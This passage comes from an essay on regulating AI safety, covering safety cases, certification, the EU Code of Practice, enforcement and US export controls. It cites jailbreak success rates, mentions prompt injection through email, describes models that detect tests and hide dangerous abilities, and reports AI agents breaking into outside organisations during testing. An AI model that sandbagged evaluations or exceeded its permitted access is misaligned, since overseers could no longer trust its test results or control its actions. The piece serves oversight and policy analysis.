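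| Safety case | An argument, with evidence, that a system meets a risk limit in a defined setting | An argument that may also set the limit |
| Red-teaming | A staged attack that tests whether an organisation detects it and responds | Probing a model for harmful answers, then updating its safeguards |

The complaint about safety cases is serious. An engineer starts with a target and uses the safety case to show that the system meets it, but Google DeepMind's framework derives its robustness target from the safety case. A company that sets the target while making the safety case can choose one its model already meets. The complaint about red-teaming is also fair. Most published tests of Claude, GPT and Gemini measured what the model did, and few measured whether the company's staff noticed the attack.

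But Khlaaf and Myers West write mainly about military and other critical systems, and many of the methods they defend come from accident prevention. For example, engineers give a protective function a Safety Integrity Level based on how often it fails when needed. At the lowest level, it fails 1% to 10% of the time, and at the highest, 0.001% to 0.01%. In Gray Swan's tests, 1.4% of single attempts got past GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards against chemical weapons, which would put those safeguards at the lowest level. That rating would mean little, because attackers search for the requests that get through and then repeat them. A standard for safeguards would also have to specify the attacker's skill, time and money.

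### What a certificate cannot foresee

Opponents reply that a certificate describes a system on the day of the test, and that too much changes afterwards. New attacks appear, such as the automated method of generating universal jailbreaks that AISI announced. The developer may connect the model to email, which exposes it to prompt injections that could not reach it before. The alternatives to the model change too, so a standard based on uplift may forbid help that free tools now give.

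Repairs also complicate certification, because each one changes the product. If a certificate covered only the exact version tested, Anthropic would have needed a new certificate before releasing the classifier that blocked Amazon's technique.

It is also unclear what the certificate would cover. Aviation authorities certify a particular design against specific requirements, and Khlaaf and Myers West point out that there is no standard test for a "generic" vehicle. They use the comparison to criticise general benchmarks, but it is an equally good argument against a single certificate for a general-purpose model. A regulator could instead certify particular uses, such as tutoring or writing software. That would help with accidents, but an attacker who gets access to a tutoring product will use it for other things.

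These are good objections to a certificate that nobody revisits, but the US Federal Aviation Administration both approves each aircraft design before it enters service and can order repairs or ground the fleet afterwards. It certified the Boeing 737 MAX in 2017. After two crashes killed 346 people, regulators around the world grounded the aircraft in March 2019, and the agency let it fly again in November 2020, once Boeing had changed the flight-control software. Certification had missed a fatal flaw and the grounding came only after people had died, yet few would conclude that aviation should give up either certification or the power to ground aircraft.

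Aviation is an imperfect guide to misuse, since most crashes are accidents. Research on AI incident reporting has a similar bias. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) draws lessons from nine safety-critical industries but leaves out security incidents in which outsiders compromise an AI system.

### Europe's Code of Practice

European law combines an assessment before release with duties that continue afterwards. The EU's binding AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce the risks they pose. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) describes one way to do this in its Safety and Security chapter. Signing the Code is voluntary, and companies may show that they comply with the Act by other means. Following the Code does not conclusively prove compliance.

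The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the text with a statement by the experts who led the drafting. They assumed the duties would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. The Act presumes a model is in the top category if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and the experts warned that hundreds of models might soon pass that threshold.

Before release, a company that follows the Code goes through four steps:

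1. It identifies the risks, which must include CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control, and describes how each could lead to harm.
2. It evaluates the model and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. Its testers must be at least as good at drawing out the model's abilities as the attackers it is worried about.
3. It compares the result with risk levels that it defined in advance, leaving a margin in case attackers get round the safeguards.
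4. If the risk is unacceptable, it withholds or restricts the model, adds safeguards and starts again.

The company then explains its decision in a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. The report is due by the release date, but the AI Office may allow up to 15 more business days if the company submits a shorter interim report. This falls far short of what supporters of certification want, because the company sets the acceptable level of risk, decides whether its model meets it, and does not need the regulator's approval to go ahead.

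The Model Report has to list the foreseeable conditions under which the company's justification would no longer hold. This requirement does answer the objection that certificates go out of date, because the company in effect states what would make its own certificate expire.

The Code is vaguer about how strong safeguards against jailbreaks must be. To protect a model's weights from theft, companies have to plan for attackers comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million. But safeguards against jailbreaks need only be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", and the Code doesn't specify the attacker's budget or skill. It's therefore unclear whether FAR.AI's lower bound of about $14,000 for the best-defended models would meet the requirement.

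Companies can fill the gap themselves. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template based largely on the Code, proposes a firm test for models that could help novices make chemical or biological weapons. Before release, the developer must verify that red-teamers cannot find a universal jailbreak in thousands of hours of testing. For dangerous cyber capabilities, the template requires identity checks and monitoring, but only "best-effort" refusal training and filters.

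Anthropic's early classifiers show how such a test could mislead. The prototype would have passed, even though it refused too many ordinary requests to be sold. The more usable version in the public challenge would have failed. The result also depends on the testers' skill.

### Testing again after release

Under the Code, a company has to repeat the full assessment when it has good reason to think that its justification for releasing the model no longer holds. The examples include:

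- one of the conditions listed in the Model Report has come about;
- the model has changed, for instance through further training, new tools or more computing power for each answer;
- people are using the model differently, or in different products;
- a serious incident or near miss has involved this model or a similar one;
- new evidence suggests that the earlier tests were inaccurate.

A near miss at one company can therefore oblige others to retest, which makes sense because attacks often carry over between models. If a company changes its model in a way that undermines the justification, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. A repair that only strengthens the safeguards does not undermine the justification, so the company can release it immediately.

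The list does not mention jailbreaks. A universal jailbreak would presumably count as evidence that the earlier tests were wrong, but the company decides whether it does, and only has to act "within a reasonable amount of time". A company must also update the report on its most capable models every six months, unless their abilities, tendencies and tools have stayed the same. That exception suits accidents better than misuse, because attackers can find new ways to jailbreak a model that has not changed.

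Between assessments, the company monitors the model. The Code suggests using bug bounties and reporting channels, and watching public forums and known malware. The company must also give enough independent evaluators free access to its most capable released model, to a version with the fewest safeguards, and to the models' written reasoning where it is available. It may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules. It may delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days only if publishing would materially increase the risk or there is a similarly exceptional reason.

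This is much more generous than the biology bounties that Anthropic and OpenAI run, whose confidentiality agreements have no such limit. But the protection may not cover bounty hunters, because the company selects the evaluators. A company could also argue that publishing almost any biology jailbreak would increase the risk.

Serious incidents have fixed deadlines, counted from the day the company learns that its model was involved:

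| Result of the incident | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or theft of model weights | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights obligations | 15 days |

The company then has to send an update at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. Anthropic spent ten days tracing the 2025 espionage campaign, so under the five-day rule its first report might have been due before it finished investigating. But Amazon's jailbreak of Fable 5 caused no known harm, so none of these deadlines would have applied to it.

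### Enforcement by late 2026

During the Code's first year, the Commission promised to treat companies that had signed it but not yet fully carried it out as acting in good faith. Its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. Gao (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a Chinese news report, lists them by article of the Act:

1. The AI Office can demand documents and information (Article 91).
2. It can evaluate a model and require access to it (Article 92).
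3. It can order the company to correct problems (Article 93).
4. It can impose fines (Article 101).

The fines can reach 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A Commission spokesman said in September that in extreme cases the Commission could also "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Companies have longer, until August 2027, to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

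The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) relays a Euronews report that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their agents had broken into outside organisations. Both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient.

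Both incidents occurred while the companies were testing their models, which raises a legal problem. Lawyers told reporters that the Act's exemption for research covers such testing. The Code applies both during development and after release, but it is voluntary and cannot extend the law. If the lawyers are right, the Commission may be unable to enforce the parts of the Code that apply only during development.

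In November the Commission sent both companies more questions, about the number of incidents, their effects in the EU and what the companies had changed. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) also describes an open letter from three campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers. The signatories want the Commission to follow up its questions with its full range of powers, from model evaluations to fines and removal from the market. They also point out that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and ask the EU to build the capacity to check these declarations.

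That capacity is small. The EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). A year earlier, the experts who drafted the chapter had called for 100 in the AI Office's safety unit. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face from a company blog post.

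### Who may test and who may block in the United States

In June 2026 the American government showed that it could stop a model when it placed Fable 5 under export controls. It has done less to settle who may test models. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reports that outside testing before release depends on whether companies are willing to cooperate. The table compares the European rules with American practice in the Fable 5 case.

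| Question | European Union | United States, Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Who tests before release? | The company and, with some exceptions, independent evaluators | The company, and the government and private testers it admits |
| What leads to a new test? | Events listed in the Code | Agreement between the company and officials |
| Who can stop the model? | The European Commission | The Commerce Department |
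| What is legally binding? | The AI Act, but not the Code | Export law; early access and faster reporting are commitments by Anthropic |

The American commitments have some force, because Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick can reimpose the controls if Anthropic breaks them. But they came out of an emergency negotiation and bind only Anthropic. A competitor cannot learn from them which jailbreaks it must report or what would get its model suspended.

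The EU has more detailed rules than the United States but has not yet stopped a model. The United States stopped one quickly, without a published rule. Speed would matter in a real emergency, but published rules let developers prepare and let courts check whether officials followed them.

Congress could write such rules. Democrats won both chambers in November 2026, partly because voters were concerned about AI and data centres, according to surveys in a Financial Times report that Uuk summarises. Commission president Ursula von der Leyen said working with the new Congress offered a chance to discuss global rules, though it would take time.

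### Limits on testers

Certification and continuing duties both depend on skilled testers, who are short of time. Some told Axios that they now get days to study a model before release, down from weeks. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. AISI had two or three days with the launch version of Fable 5. Following the Code's suggestion would have meant delaying the launch or giving AISI access sooner.

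Access is also limited, because several testers often share one connection to the model, with a cap on the number of requests. FAR.AI's first stage of screening tried 1,000 random combinations of techniques on 40 requests each, for a total of 40,000 requests per model. With a cap of 1,000 requests a day, that stage would take 40 days.

Harder tests also cost more. EquiStamp, an evaluation company, was asked to build a cybersecurity benchmark from serious unpublished flaws. Its chief executive, Chris Canal, said one such flaw costs $50,000 to $100,000 and that the Russian and North Korean governments bid up the price. A benchmark with 20 of them would cost $1 million to $2 million, and each flaw would lose its value as a test once published.

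Lawrence Chan, who used to work at METR, traces many of these problems to the fact that companies grant access voluntarily. Testers have to stay on a company's "good side", he told Axios, so it is hard for them to demand more time or publish harsh findings. The Code's definition of an independent evaluator rules out financial or managerial dependence on the company, but an evaluator can meet that definition and still worry about losing access to the next model.

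Models have also started to recognise when someone is testing them. A model that does so may hide a dangerous ability, undermining an argument that it is too weak to cause harm. It may also refuse more often than in ordinary use, making its safeguards look stronger than they are. A separate classifier should be less affected, since it scores the same text the same way whoever sends it.

In 2015 American regulators accused Volkswagen of programming diesel cars to detect an emissions test and to cut pollution only while the test lasted. Researchers had found the discrepancy by measuring emissions on the road. Unlike Volkswagen's software, which engineers designed to detect tests, an AI model can learn to recognise them without anyone intending it. In both cases testers have to compare behaviour in the test with behaviour in use. For AI, that means making tests look like real work and checking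 the results against records of how the released model behaves.

Testers can also read a model's reasoning for signs that it has identified a possible test, which is a good reason for the Code's rule on access to that reasoning. The method works only while the reasoning stays readable and reflects what the model is doing. In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

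Some evaluators want testing to start earlier. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation company Apollo Research, argues that a capable model with bad goals could do damage during training or internal tests. The Hugging Face break-in supports that view. But most outsiders who would misuse a model still first get access at release, so earlier tests would have to be added to those before and after release.

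### Making a continuing duty enforceable

A duty to "keep improving" is nearly impossible to enforce, because a company can always point to something it has improved. An enforceable duty needs events and dates that an outsider can check. The Code has many of these for reporting but hardly any for fixing flaws. A company could leave a flaw open for a year without missing a reporting deadline, as long as it told the AI Office about the incident on time and sent an update every four weeks.

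Retesting could start automatically when an independent expert confirms a universal jailbreak, when the company gives the model a new kind of tool, or when six months have passed, even if the model has not changed. The company would have no say in whether an event was important enough to require retesting. To keep the cost down, testers could begin with a short round of adaptive attacks and repeat the full assessment only if the results were worse than before.

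Repair deadlines are harder to set, since adjusting a classifier may take days but redesigning one may take months. A regulator could set two deadlines. Within days of a serious jailbreak, the company would have to block the whole subject for everyone except vetted organisations, much as Anthropic did with biology when it launched Fable 5. It would have longer to make a repair that restores access for other legitimate users, and the inconvenience to customers would give it a reason to hurry.

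A power to suspend a model works best in steps. If officials can only withdraw the whole model or do nothing, they may hesitate over a real danger or overreact to a small one. They could begin by restricting one subject or one tool, and withdraw the model only if attackers could still get dangerous help. The order should state the evidence and what the company must show to have the restriction lifted. Secret details should go to a court or an independent expert.

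These powers work only on hosted models, so the case for a firm standard before release is strongest for open-weight models. Developers of hosted models could face a less strict standard at launch, but only if the regulator has enough staff to detect missed deadlines.
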